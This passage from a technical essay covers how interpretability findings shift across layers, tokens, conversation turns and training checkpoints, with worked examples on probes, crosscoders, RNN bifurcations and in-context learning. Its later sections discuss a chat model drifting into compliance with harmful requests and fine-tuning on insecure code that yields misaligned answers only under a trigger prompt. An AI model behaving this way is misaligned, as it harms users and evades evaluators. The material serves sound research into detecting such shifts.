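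Lampinen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the model's representations adjust to the role it is playing. Both the swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories fit this explanation. But a role alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model represent a falsehood as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared falsehoods the figure would have accepted, such as the existence of a light-carrying aether, with falsehoods on similar topics that he would have rejected. Prompted models adopted the identity every time, but the accepted falsehoods scored only a little higher than the rejected ones and stayed on the false side. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised their scores by just 0.05, on a scale where the average falsehood is 0 and the average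 truth is 1.

In the consciousness and chakra conversations, the model's side has already been making the disputed claims for several turns. That may matter more than the assigned role, although the two studies also used different models, topics and probes. I don't think the evidence rules out any explanation, but the simplest one, which combines the probe with the role, is that the direction partly tracks which answer fits the position the speaker has taken, and that on general facts this answer is also the true one.

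### Why each layer needs its own translator

The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a direction found at layer 10 can be applied at layer 30. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, and a direction often keeps its meaning a few layers away, but small changes add up. If a feature's direction turned by 5 degrees per layer in the same plane, the cosine similarity between its directions in adjacent layers would be 0.996, but between layers 18 apart it would be zero.

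The logit lens ignores this problem, because it multiplies the vector h from every layer by the same output matrix W (the unembedding matrix). Suppose layer 10 stores the evidence for "Sorry" on the first of two coordinates, later layers copy it to the second, and W reads only the second. At layer 10 the vector is (4, 0), and the logit lens finds no evidence for "Sorry" at all. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible intermediate predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo. The tuned lens therefore inserts a learned matrix A and offset b for each layer:

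logits at layer l = W(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until these logits match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the example, a matrix that moves the first coordinate to the second would recover the evidence. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) calls Aₗ and bₗ together a translator and also applies the method to recurrent language models, which suggests that the need for translation comes from stacking layers rather than from attention. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), researchers have since measured the change between layers directly by splitting it into a rigid rotation and a remainder.

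When a translator works well at a layer, the final prediction is already predictable there, but the model may not have computed it yet. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains Kraków, a middle layer might represent only Poland. A translator trained on final outputs could still decode "Warsaw" there, because Poland predicts Warsaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that the tuned lens skips such intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does. The layer at which a decoded answer changes therefore depends partly on the decoder. Classifiers that judge an answer from its whole path through the layers learn how to combine the layers, so they too can succeed even if no direction keeps its meaning.

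Translation also doesn't give different layers a common set of features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a single dictionary for all the layers of a Pythia model. With tuned-lens translators applied first, features looked slightly more active across several layers on one measure, but less so on another that pooled many tokens.

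### The same network in rotated coordinates

Between checkpoints there is a more basic difficulty, because a network's behaviour doesn't determine the coordinates of its residual stream. Take a rotation matrix Q and replace every residual vector h with hQ. If W is a matrix that reads from the stream, replace it with QᵀW. Then

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW,

because QQᵀ is the identity. Matrices that write to the stream must rotate their outputs in the same way. After that, every layer receives the same information as before and the model gives the same answers.

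For example, suppose a vector (3, 1) and a reading weight (1, 0) have a dot product of 3 at one checkpoint. By a later checkpoint, a quarter turn has changed the vector to (−1, 3) and the weight to (0, 1). Their dot product is still 3, so the model's behaviour hasn't changed. But a probe left at (1, 0) now gives −1 instead of 3. It fails because the direction (1, 0) stands for something different at the second checkpoint.

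*ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before passing it to a layer. Rotating the vector doesn't change that size. Gains that rescale individual coordinates would break the symmetry, so they must first be merged into the neighbouring weights. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms numerically that a compensated rotation preserves the computation to about 14 decimal places, while an uncompensated one changes it.

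The symmetry makes such rotations possible, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that training actually produces them. In nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters, trained from different random seeds, a sparse autoencoder fitted to one model reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant average would. Applying a single rotation, fitted to one batch of paired activations, raised the variance explained to between 85% and 99%. The rotations were about as far from the identity as random ones would be. The paper says that the same account holds between checkpoints of one run, where it would matter most for the training axis.

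Another result in the preprint is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between separate runs. Before any rotation was applied, the features of two models matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. The best matches between two randomly rotated dictionaries of 16,000 directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.2. The dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high match isn't evidence about the models. Whatever the explanation, similar feature vectors didn't guarantee that the features worked in the other model. The random rotation between separate runs also can't be used to estimate the rotation between neighbouring checkpoints, because those checkpoints share almost their entire history.

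### Matching features across checkpoints

Fitting a separate dictionary to every checkpoint and pairing up the most similar features is unreliable, because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features even from the same data. Crosscoders avoid the pairing. A crosscoder reads the activations of several checkpoints on the same token and computes one shared list of feature strengths f. It then reconstructs each checkpoint c with that checkpoint's own directions:

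x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

A feature keeps the same index at every checkpoint, but its direction can change. It is identified by the tokens on which it is active, so it remains the same feature even if the residual stream rotates between checkpoints.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, usually comparing three checkpoints at a time. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by up to 18%. For checkpoints far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35, which is a 30% fall in that probability, and more features were never active. The reconstruction is therefore good but incomplete, and a missing feature could lie in the part that the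 crosscoder didn't reconstruct.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing a feature would affect the model's choice between grammatical and ungrammatical verbs. To see when the feature mattered, they divided its effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints, so effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 become shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In Pythia, accuracy on this task rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off. But the features the model used for the task kept changing. Detectors for particular word fragments faded, and detectors for broader classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, became important only by 286 billion tokens.

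Some trajectories look odd. One feature that detected the word fragment "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, as if it had almost vanished and then returned. Without an independent record of which features are the same, it's difficult to tell a true return from an error in matching or in the estimated effects. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that people labelled the features subjectively and that the gradient-based estimates don't guarantee causation.

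*Learning to Read Out* applies a related method to one set of weights, the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each row belongs to one vocabulary token, and its dot product with the final residual vector gives that token's logit. These weights therefore share a space with the activations, and the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature can move the logits.

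### Smooth paths from random steps

Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to draw the path of a state with thousands of coordinates. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. If a path lies mostly in the first two components, the system seems to have only a few important degrees of freedom.

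Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path with no structure at all looks the same. For a long random walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The formula is for long walks, but for a walk of only 15 positions, about the length of many recorded conversations, the first two shares are still 61% and 15%.

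The reason is that independent random steps in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them, so the biggest differences are between early and late positions. The first component follows half a wave from the start of the walk to its end, and component k follows k half-waves:

position on component k at step t ∝ cos(πkt/n),

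where n is the number of steps. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give looping figures known as Lissajous curves. A plot with a smooth arc and a turning point halfway can therefore come from pure noise, and the turning point isn't a switch.

Adding realistic features to the walk doesn't remove the effect. Momentum leaves the shares unchanged in long walks. A steady drift goes mainly into the first component, while the others behave as before. A drift of only 5% of each random step's length raises the first share from 61% to about 82% over 1,000 steps. The 68% to 83% measured in grokking networks could therefore come from random motion with a slight drift.

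A random walk in a bowl-shaped valley first spreads out as it would on flat ground, then stays at a fixed distance from the bottom, where the inward pull balances the random steps. If each step moves the state 1% of the way back, this distance is about seven step lengths, and the walk reaches it after roughly 50 steps. In a space of very many dimensions, the walk practically never returns to the bottom, so a path that circles at a distance from a minimum has not necessarily reached another attractor.

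Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these models with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, its path closely resembled a random walk but had extra variance along the first component, so they conclude that its variances look like those of a random walk with drift. The drift is real information about training, but noise would produce the same curves in the other components.

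A trajectory plot needs to be compared with artificial paths that have the same number of saved positions, similar step lengths and the same overall drift, analysed in the same way. One simple way to make such a path is to shuffle the steps between positions and add them up again, which preserves the start, the end and every individual step. If step sizes shrink during training, the shuffling should stay within stretches of training where the steps are similar in size. Shuffling the positions themselves makes the test too easy to pass, because it destroys the continuity that any gradual path has. If the real path has a larger first component than the artificial ones, or a bend that they lack, that difference needs an explanation. Another check is whether components found in some runs predict behaviour in others.

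### Directions that did transfer

Some directions keep working after the weights change. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted truth probes before and after several kinds of fine-tuning. After training on historical characters, the new direction had a cosine of 0.97 with the old one in one comparison and 0.82 in another. After fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, the cosine was about 0.58. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to zero, so even this rotated direction kept a lot in common with the original. When measured with the old probe, false statements endorsing historical atrocities still moved towards the true side, at least as far as when measured with a new probe.

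A more thorough method of character training reduced the cosine to 0.40, and the choice of probe then affected the conclusion. Both the old and new probes showed that falsehoods from the character's era had moved towards the true side, but only the new probe showed that modern truths had moved towards the false side. The new probe's result matched a behavioural test, in which the trained model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

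Transfer can also depend on the layer. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. The best evidence for transfer across turns is causal. Limiting movement along the Assistant Axis still reduced harmful behaviour in long conversations, so the direction kept at least some of its effect.

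When two models use different coordinates, a learned map can convert a direction from one model to the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that probes and steering vectors need different conversion rules. Suppose model B represents a feature at twice the scale of model A. A steering vector of length 1 in A must have length 2 in B to produce the same change, but a probe weight of 1 must become 0.5 to give the same score. In general, the map from A to B converts a steering vector, and the transpose of the map from B to A converts a probe. The two rules are the same if the map is a pure rotation. The same reasoning applies to two checkpoints or two layers.

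*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested learned maps between models of different sizes. Probes transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply were transferred from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. They worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages but hardly worked for the others. The models and the map were the same for every language, so success with one vector doesn't guarantee that another will transfer.

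## How do the time axes affect one another, and can one stand in for another?

A probe that works at one checkpoint can fail at a later one because training has changed how the network produces its activations. In turn, the network's behavior over a sequence affects the gradient, and therefore how training changes the weights.

### When do the weights count as fixed?

When a model with 24 layers writes a reply of 500 tokens, it runs 500 full passes, or 12,000 layer steps, and no training steps. A training step also includes passes through the layers, because computing the gradient requires the model's predictions, but ordinary pretraining doesn't involve generating tokens.

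The weights are frozen while the model generates text, but treating them as frozen during training is an approximation. One training step changes each layer only slightly, but a small change can have a large effect if the network applies the same rule many times. For example, a recurrent network with a single unit that updates its state by z ← az + 1 settles at 1/(1 − a) when a is between 0 and 1. Raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 moves this resting value from 2 to 2.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 moves it from 50 to 100.

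The unit also takes time to settle. At a = 0.99, it needs about 70 steps to get halfway from 0 to its resting value. If an optimizer changed a noticeably every ten steps without resetting the unit, the resting value would keep changing before the unit could reach it. Freezing the weights therefore works only if the fast process finishes, or is reset, before the weights have changed much.

### Bifurcations that disturb the training of recurrent networks

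The axes interact most clearly in recurrent networks. These networks apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, and the training gradient passes back through all those steps.

In the one-unit network, the resting value changes with a at the rate 1/(1 − a)², which is 4 at a = 0.5, 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. This factor enters the gradient of any loss that depends on the resting value. At a = 1 the resting value has moved off to infinity and the network has lost its only attractor. Just before that point, a training step of the usual size can throw the weights far away. (On a finite sequence the gradient stays finite. After 100 steps from 0 at a = 1, the derivative of the state with respect to a is 4,950.)

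Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, credit Doya with noticing in 1992 that a bifurcation in a single-unit network can make the loss jump during training. Their own contribution is a set of proofs for piecewise-linear recurrent networks, which follow the rule

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, zₜ₋₁) + h.

The diagonal matrix A carries each unit's own value forward, W connects the units, and h is a constant. Negative values count as zero in the middle term, so the state space divides into regions within which the rule is linear. The theorems concern a stable fixed point or cycle, whose multipliers are the factors by which small displacements from it grow or shrink on each pass.

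| Bifurcation | What happens over sequence time | Gradient of the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate transcritical | The fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as a multiplier approaches +1 | Grows without limit |
| Border collision | The fixed point or cycle meets the border between two linear regions and changes its behaviour or disappears | Falls to zero |
| Degenerate flip (proved for fixed points) | A multiplier reaches −1, and infinitely many two-step cycles exist nearby | Falls to zero |

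These results hold for any number of units and with external inputs. They don't cover networks with smooth units, and Eisenmann and colleagues have no proofs for several other common bifurcations. An exploding or vanishing gradient is also different from a jump in the loss, although the two often coincide.

In one experiment, two parameters of a small network were trained to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. In both plotted training runs, the loss and the gradient jumped as the parameters crossed a bifurcation curve. In another experiment, a network with 272 parameters was trained on voltage recordings from a rodent's nerve cell. The network was already producing realistic spikes when a degenerate transcritical bifurcation sent its states towards minus infinity, and it lost what it had learned.

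Generalized teacher forcing can prevent this failure. At every step of training, it replaces the network's state with a mixture of that state, with weight 1 − α, and a state inferred from the data, with weight α. If a displacement in the one-unit network normally grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, the mixture reduces this factor to (1 − α) × 1.25, which is below 1 if α exceeds 0.2. The theorem gives the same kind of threshold for whole networks. If the norms of A and W add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation during training. For other types of bifurcation, the evidence is only experimental, such as a ten-unit network whose loss fell smoothly at α = 0.1 but jumped several times without forcing. Forcing is applied only during training, so displacements grow by the full factor again when the network later runs alone.

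In ordinary pretraining, the gradient never passes through a chain of the transformer's own samples. Training could therefore make the model prone to repetition loops, a large change in its dynamics across tokens, while barely changing the pretraining loss.

### A sudden drop in the loss without a bifurcation

The converse inference, from a jump in the loss to a bifurcation, isn't safe even in recurrent networks. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, give a counterexample with one state variable κ and one trainable parameter r:

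dκ/dt = r + κ².

When r is negative, a state that starts at κ = 0 converges to a fixed point. That fixed point disappears at r = 0, but for small positive r the state still moves slowly near its ghost at 0, then reaches infinity at time π/(2√r). The output is 0 until then and 1 afterwards. The task is to switch the output at a given time T within a period of 2T, and the loss is how long the output is wrong.

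For T = 100, the correct r is about 0.00025. Training starts at ten times this value, where the output switches at time 32 and is wrong for 68 time units. The gradient is proportional to r^(−3/2), so it becomes about 32 times steeper as r falls to the correct value. At a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the first 1,270 or so updates halve r but reduce the loss only from 68 to 55. Another 270 or so bring the loss close to zero. In the simulation by Dinc and colleagues, the loss dropped around update 1,500. r stayed positive throughout the run, so training never crossed the bifurcation at r = 0.

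A learning rate that is too high makes r overshoot. Once r falls below a quarter of its correct value, the output never switches within the task, so the loss is flat and learning stops. For T = 100, this happens at learning rates above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The limit is inversely proportional to the fifth power of T, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 32. Training can get stuck this way while r is still positive, again without a bifurcation. In a network of 100 units with a rank-one connection matrix, however, a high learning rate caused a bifurcation, and the gradient practically vanished afterwards.

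Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, explain why one task can improve abruptly near a bifurcation while another gets worse. Close to the bifurcation, small displacements die away slowly, so the effects of a change in the weights accumulate over the sequence. They accumulate mostly along one pattern of change in the states, and the errors from every task have to act through that pattern. Let a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the losses of two tasks rise along it. Gradient descent then changes the loss of each task i at a rate proportional to

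−aᵢ(a₁ + a₂).

If a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, training to minimise the sum of the two losses lowers the first at rate 6 and raises the second at rate 2. Something similar happened in a network trained to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and to follow a closed orbit from others. Its loss on the orbit rose as it learned the fixed points, around step 8,800. The prediction worked best when a bifurcation occurred well apart from others. According to the paper, slower changes in the dynamics can amplify learning in the same way, so a peak in sensitivity isn't proof of a bifurcation.

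Avoiding abrupt restructuring of a network's dynamics during training may not be desirable. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) reports that such restructuring destabilised the gradients but eventually helped training, and that encouraging it led to faster learning of useful attractors.

### Training makes single layers more sensitive

For transformers, Farid measured how training changes the sensitivity of a forward pass at eleven checkpoints of a 6-layer Pythia model with 70 million parameters and six checkpoints of a 12-layer one with 160 million. Nudge the residual stream slightly as it enters a layer, in the direction that the layer amplifies most. The stretching factor σ is the size of the change at the output divided by the size of the nudge. Since the residual stream itself usually gets longer from layer to layer, the per-layer exponent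 subtracts this growth:

per-layer exponent = ln σ − ln(length after the layer / length before it).

If a layer stretches a nudge sixfold while the stream doubles in length, the layer's exponent is ln(6/2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The whole-stack exponent is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the section on layers, which doesn't subtract the growth in length.

| Farid's measurement | Pythia 70M, untrained | Pythia 70M, trained | Pythia 160M, untrained | Pythia 160M, trained |
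|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per-layer exponent | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent | 0.87 | About 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the smaller model, the factor by which a typical layer stretched a small perturbation, beyond the growth in length, rose from about 2 to 10. Six layers that each stretched the same direction 10-fold would together stretch a perturbation about a million-fold. The actual factor for the whole stack, including the growth in length, rose only from roughly 180 to 700.

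The layers' combined stretch falls short of a million because they amplify different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can stretch a nudge tenfold, but the two together stretch every nudge by 10 rather than 100. The coherence in the table measures how well the layers align. It is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' separate stretches, without subtracting growth from either. It is 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out along the direction the next layer is most sensitive to, and 0.5 in the example. Its fall from 0.67 to 0.36 shows that the layers became less aligned as they became more sensitive.

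The two exponents also followed different schedules. In the smaller model, the whole-stack exponent settled by step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training, while the per-layer exponent was still rising at the last checkpoint. A researcher who tracked only single layers could wrongly conclude that the forward pass as a whole kept getting more sensitive. These measurements come from two small models, with eight prompts of 16 tokens each. They also describe the most sensitive direction, and an actual change of input may have little component along it.

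### Can a layer do the work of a training step?

A stronger claim is that one axis can replace another, not just affect it. Language models often get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, although their weights don't change. One proposed explanation for this in-context learning is that the layers carry out gradient descent on the examples, so that layers take the place of training steps.

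In a simple case, the two computations are identical. Suppose the model y = wx starts with w = 0 and is trained on the examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss is half the sum of squared errors, so its gradient at w = 0 is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.0, and the model then predicts 3.0 for x = 3.

Now let an attention layer compute the prediction. Each example's x is its key, its y is its value, and the query is 3. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each value by the product of key and query. With the result scaled by 0.1, the output is

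0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0.

Training and attention give the same result for any examples because both add up the same products η·yᵢ·xᵢ·x, where η is the step size and x is the query. Training sums over the examples and then multiplies by the query, while attention multiplies each example by the query and then sums.

The correct answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. A second step needs the remaining errors, which a layer can compute by subtracting the current prediction for each example from its y. This changes the values from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. A second attention layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which raises the prediction from 3 to 4.5. A second training step would give the same prediction, so layer depth stands in for training time in this construction.

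The match requires the learned matrices to pick out x as key and query and y as value. Each example's x and y must also be available at the same position, although a prompt normally puts them in separate tokens. The attention must be linear, because ordinary softmax attention gives a weighted average of the values 2 and 4, and that average, here about 3.9, can never reach 6. The examples must also be able to attend to one another in both directions. In a language model, the first example can't attend to the second, so its remaining error after one layer is 1.8 instead of 1, and the second layer's prediction is 4.74 instead of 4.5.

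Farid cites von Oswald and colleagues (2022) for the construction and Ahn and colleagues (2023) for evidence that linear transformers trained on such problems learn a preconditioned version of it. But Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers trained on regression resembled gradient descent in some settings and exact least squares in others, depending on their depth and the noise in the data.

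The evidence from language models trained on ordinary text is weaker. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai et al., 2022) gave GPT models examples in the prompt, fine-tuned copies of the models on the same examples, and found similar changes in predictions and attention. But *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch et al., 2023) found comparable similarity scores in untrained models, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B and found that they behaved differently, including in how much the order of the examples mattered.

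A model that is sensitive to the order of its examples can't be using the simple construction, which sums over them, because a sum doesn't depend on order. It could still be making an update after each example. Current evidence suggests that layers can imitate gradient descent and that small models trained on regression sometimes do. Nobody has shown that large language models generally learn from a prompt this way. Some of that learning is known to work differently, through induction heads that copy patterns.

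Even if the match were exact, it would apply only to the prediction. The w in the example exists only in the activations for one prompt and is lost once that prompt is gone, whereas a real training step would still affect the next user's conversation.

### Weights that change as tokens arrive

Linear attention can also keep a running total. After each token, it adds the product of the key and value to a matrix S instead of storing them separately, and it multiplies S by the query to produce an output. In the regression example, S is a single number, which is 2 after the first pair and 10 after the second, and 0.1 × 10 × 3 again gives 3.0. Researchers call S a fast weight because the network uses it like a weight but changes it at every token.

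Simple addition takes no account of what S already predicts. The delta rule corrects the current error instead. For a single number it is

w ← w + η(y − wx)x,

which is a gradient step on the latest example. The order of the examples now matters. With η = 0.1, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 6) lead to w = 1.32 in this order and 1.28 in reverse. A single step on both together would give 1.4.

Test-time training layers develop this idea further. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun et al., 2024) replaces the running total with a small model inside the layer, either a linear model or an MLP, and updates its weights by gradient steps on a self-supervised task as the text comes in. Some of the whole system's weights therefore change during generation.

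The definitions still apply if we classify numbers by their function rather than their name. The fast weights change from token to token, so they belong to the state in token time. The ordinary weights determine how the fast ones change and remain parameters. If the software resets the fast weights for each new text, the information stored in them is lost with the context. If it saves them between conversations, they become part of the state in episode time, like an agent's notes in a file.

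### When a model trains on generated text

When developers train a model on text that it or an earlier model wrote, the randomly sampled tokens in that text can have lasting effects on the model's weights.

A very simple language model could learn only how often each word occurs. Suppose it writes 100 words, the next model learns from those 100, and so on. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first text. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. Averaged over many such chains, the word's frequency stays at 1%, but each chain keeps losing words until only one is left. The chance that two randomly drawn words differ falls by 1% per round on average, so it halves in about 69 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues (2023), whom Farid cites on this kind of training, reported that generative models trained repeatedly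 on generated data also lose the rare parts of the original distribution.

Sampling temperature can cause a drift even with unlimited text. Suppose there are only two words, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each model trains on text the previous one wrote at temperature 0.5. This temperature squares the odds, so the more common word rises to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds. If half of each training set is original text, the rise stops at 75%, where the original text offsets the effect of the low temperature. That value is an attractor over rounds of training, but within any single model's text the two probabilities stay the same throughout.

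Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of loop deliberately. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Temperature therefore affects training here, unlike in ordinary pretraining, because it changes which answers the model tries and so which ones training can reinforce.

### Would one wall clock be enough?

One could object that all of this happens in physical time. We could combine the weights, the optimizer's memory, the contexts and the outside world into one enormous state, track it in wall-clock time, and avoid choosing an axis.

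A single description can cover several time axes together, and some systems require one. If a service updates its model from user feedback in the middle of a conversation, it matters whether an update came before or after a particular reply, and only a joint record of updates and replies preserves that order.

A record in seconds depends on the hardware. When a model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip typically computes the first layer for many or all positions at once, then the second. When the model writes, the chip takes one position through all the layers before it starts the next. The order of events differs, but the vectors are the same. A server also works on many users' replies at once, so events that are close together in time may be unrelated. On a faster chip, every switch takes fewer seconds, although the network is the same.

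The joint record also leaves open what caused a change. Let B(θ, s) be the refusal rate with weights θ and context s. If both change, to θ′ and s′, the total change is

B(θ′, s′) − B(θ, s) = [B(θ′, s) − B(θ, s)] + [B(θ′, s′) − B(θ′, s)].

Wall-clock measurements give only the left-hand side of the equation. Each bracketed term on the right varies one quantity and holds the other fixed, as choosing a time axis does.

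Even the bracketed terms in the equation above don't always show which axis caused a change. Suppose the old model refuses 90% of the time in either context, while the new one refuses 90% of the time in the old context and 10% in the new. The equation changes the weights first, so it attributes the whole drop to the context. If we changed the context first, we would attribute it all to the weights. The drop requires both changes, so neither axis alone explains it.

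## How can an experiment tell which time axis a switch belongs to?

If a model refused a request last month and complies today, the cause could be an update to its weights, a different conversation or both. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed. That requires saved copies of the checkpoint, the transcript and, for an agent, its files.

### Five interventions

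Suppose a fine-tuned chat model complies with a harmful request at turn 12. The easiest test is to send the same request to the same weights as the first message of a new conversation. If the model refuses, compliance depended on something in the earlier turns. If it still complies, the cause lies in the weights, the request or something outside the context, such as a saved memory. The weights may still matter after a refusal, because another checkpoint might have refused even after the same twelve turns. To find out whether the content or the length of the conversation mattered, the experimenter should also make the request after an equally long conversation about something harmless.

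Replaying the transcript into a checkpoint from before fine-tuning tests whether the response depends on fine-tuning. If the earlier checkpoint also complies, fine-tuning isn't necessary for this response to this transcript, though it may have been necessary for producing the transcript. For example, perhaps the fine-tuned model encouraged the user with a joke at turn 3 that the earlier model would never have made. Letting the earlier checkpoint write its own replies to the same user would test whether fine-tuning affected the response in this way. If the earlier checkpoint refuses when given the original transcript, the change in weights matters, but two checkpoints can't show whether that change took ten training steps or ten thousand.

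To look for a decisive turn, the experimenter can cut the conversation after each turn and let the model and a simulated user continue it many times. This estimates the commitment probability q, the chance that the conversation reaches the outcome from that point. If the outcome becomes visible at turn 12 but q jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 at turn 7, it became likely five turns before anyone could see it. If q is 0.8 before the first turn, the outcome was likely from the start and only became visible at turn 12. If q climbs a little at every turn, no single turn is responsible. None of these results explains how training made the model respond this way.

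Copying activations tests the layer axis. It needs two runs with the same weights, such as one on a prompt that the model refuses and one on an equally long prompt that it answers. The experimenter replaces vectors in one run with those from the other at a chosen layer, then lets the remaining layers run. Copying the vectors at every position is uninformative because together they are the whole state on this axis, so the next-token prediction will match the other run's whether the copy happens at layer 2 or layer 20.

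Copying only the last position is more useful. If both prompts end in the same token, a copy before the first layer changes nothing, while a copy after the last layer transfers the whole prediction. The prediction flips somewhere in between, because by then the last position has received enough information from the others. This locates where information takes effect within one pass, but doesn't show a lasting change in behaviour.

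Such a test also needs a strict criterion for passing. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) describes copying activations from a run without a system prompt into a run with one, at the five layers the prompt changed most and, for comparison, at the five it changed least. A model passes if copying at the most-changed layers shifts the share of code lines in its answers by over one percentage point more than copying at the least-changed layers. With only ten queries per model, a change of 11 percentage points in a single reply could be enough to pass.

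Files and memory survive a cleared context, as with the agent that wrote its comments in French, so they need their own test. If the comments switch to English after the experimenter deletes the notes, the notes were maintaining the behaviour. If the agent continues in French, the cause could be the weights or some part of the outside world that nobody reset, such as messages from another agent. The experimenter can also restore the files to their state at an earlier action and keep the current context. A change in behaviour is then harder to interpret, because the context describes files that no longer exist and the agent may be reacting to the contradiction.

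### Crossing checkpoints with contexts

When two changes might work together, the experimenter needs all four combinations. The figures in this table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Compliance, short context | Compliance, long context | Effect of the long context in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 40% | +3.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 5% | 90% | +5.1 |

Fine-tuning alone raises compliance from 2% to 5% and the long context alone raises it to 40%, but together they raise it to 90%, so neither axis alone accounts for the switch. Because percentages have little room to move near 0% and 100%, we compare the effects in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The long context alone raises the log-odds from −3.9 to −0.4, an increase of 3.5. If it had also added 3.5 after fine-tuning, compliance would have risen from 5% to 63%. The interaction is the extra 1.7 in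 log-odds between 63% and the 90% observed.

As in the earlier example, fine-tuning's share of the total rise depends on the order of the changes. Fine-tuning accounts for 0.9 of the 6.1 rise in log-odds if we change the weights first, and 2.6 if we change the context first.

Establishing an interaction takes many samples. With 100 independent replies per cell, its standard error would be about 0.9, so an estimate of 1.7 would be less than two standard errors from zero. Most of the uncertainty would come from the 2% cell, which would contain only two compliant replies. With 1,000 replies per cell, the standard error would fall to 0.3.

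Four cells are too few to show when the switch happens on either axis, but a finer grid can. For example, the model might start to comply at turn 15 after 100 training steps, at turn 12 after 200 steps and at turn 8 after 300 steps. "Step 200" and "turn 12" would then describe the same point on a diagonal boundary across the grid, and further training would move the switch to an earlier turn.

### Studies that vary two axes

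Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the closest real counterpart to the invented table in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats, then asked it eight harmless questions with and without a system prompt that told it to format the answer as a Python string. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, 22.3% of the answers given with that prompt were misaligned. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The behaviour therefore required both the fine-tuning and the prompt, and a test without the prompt would have missed it.

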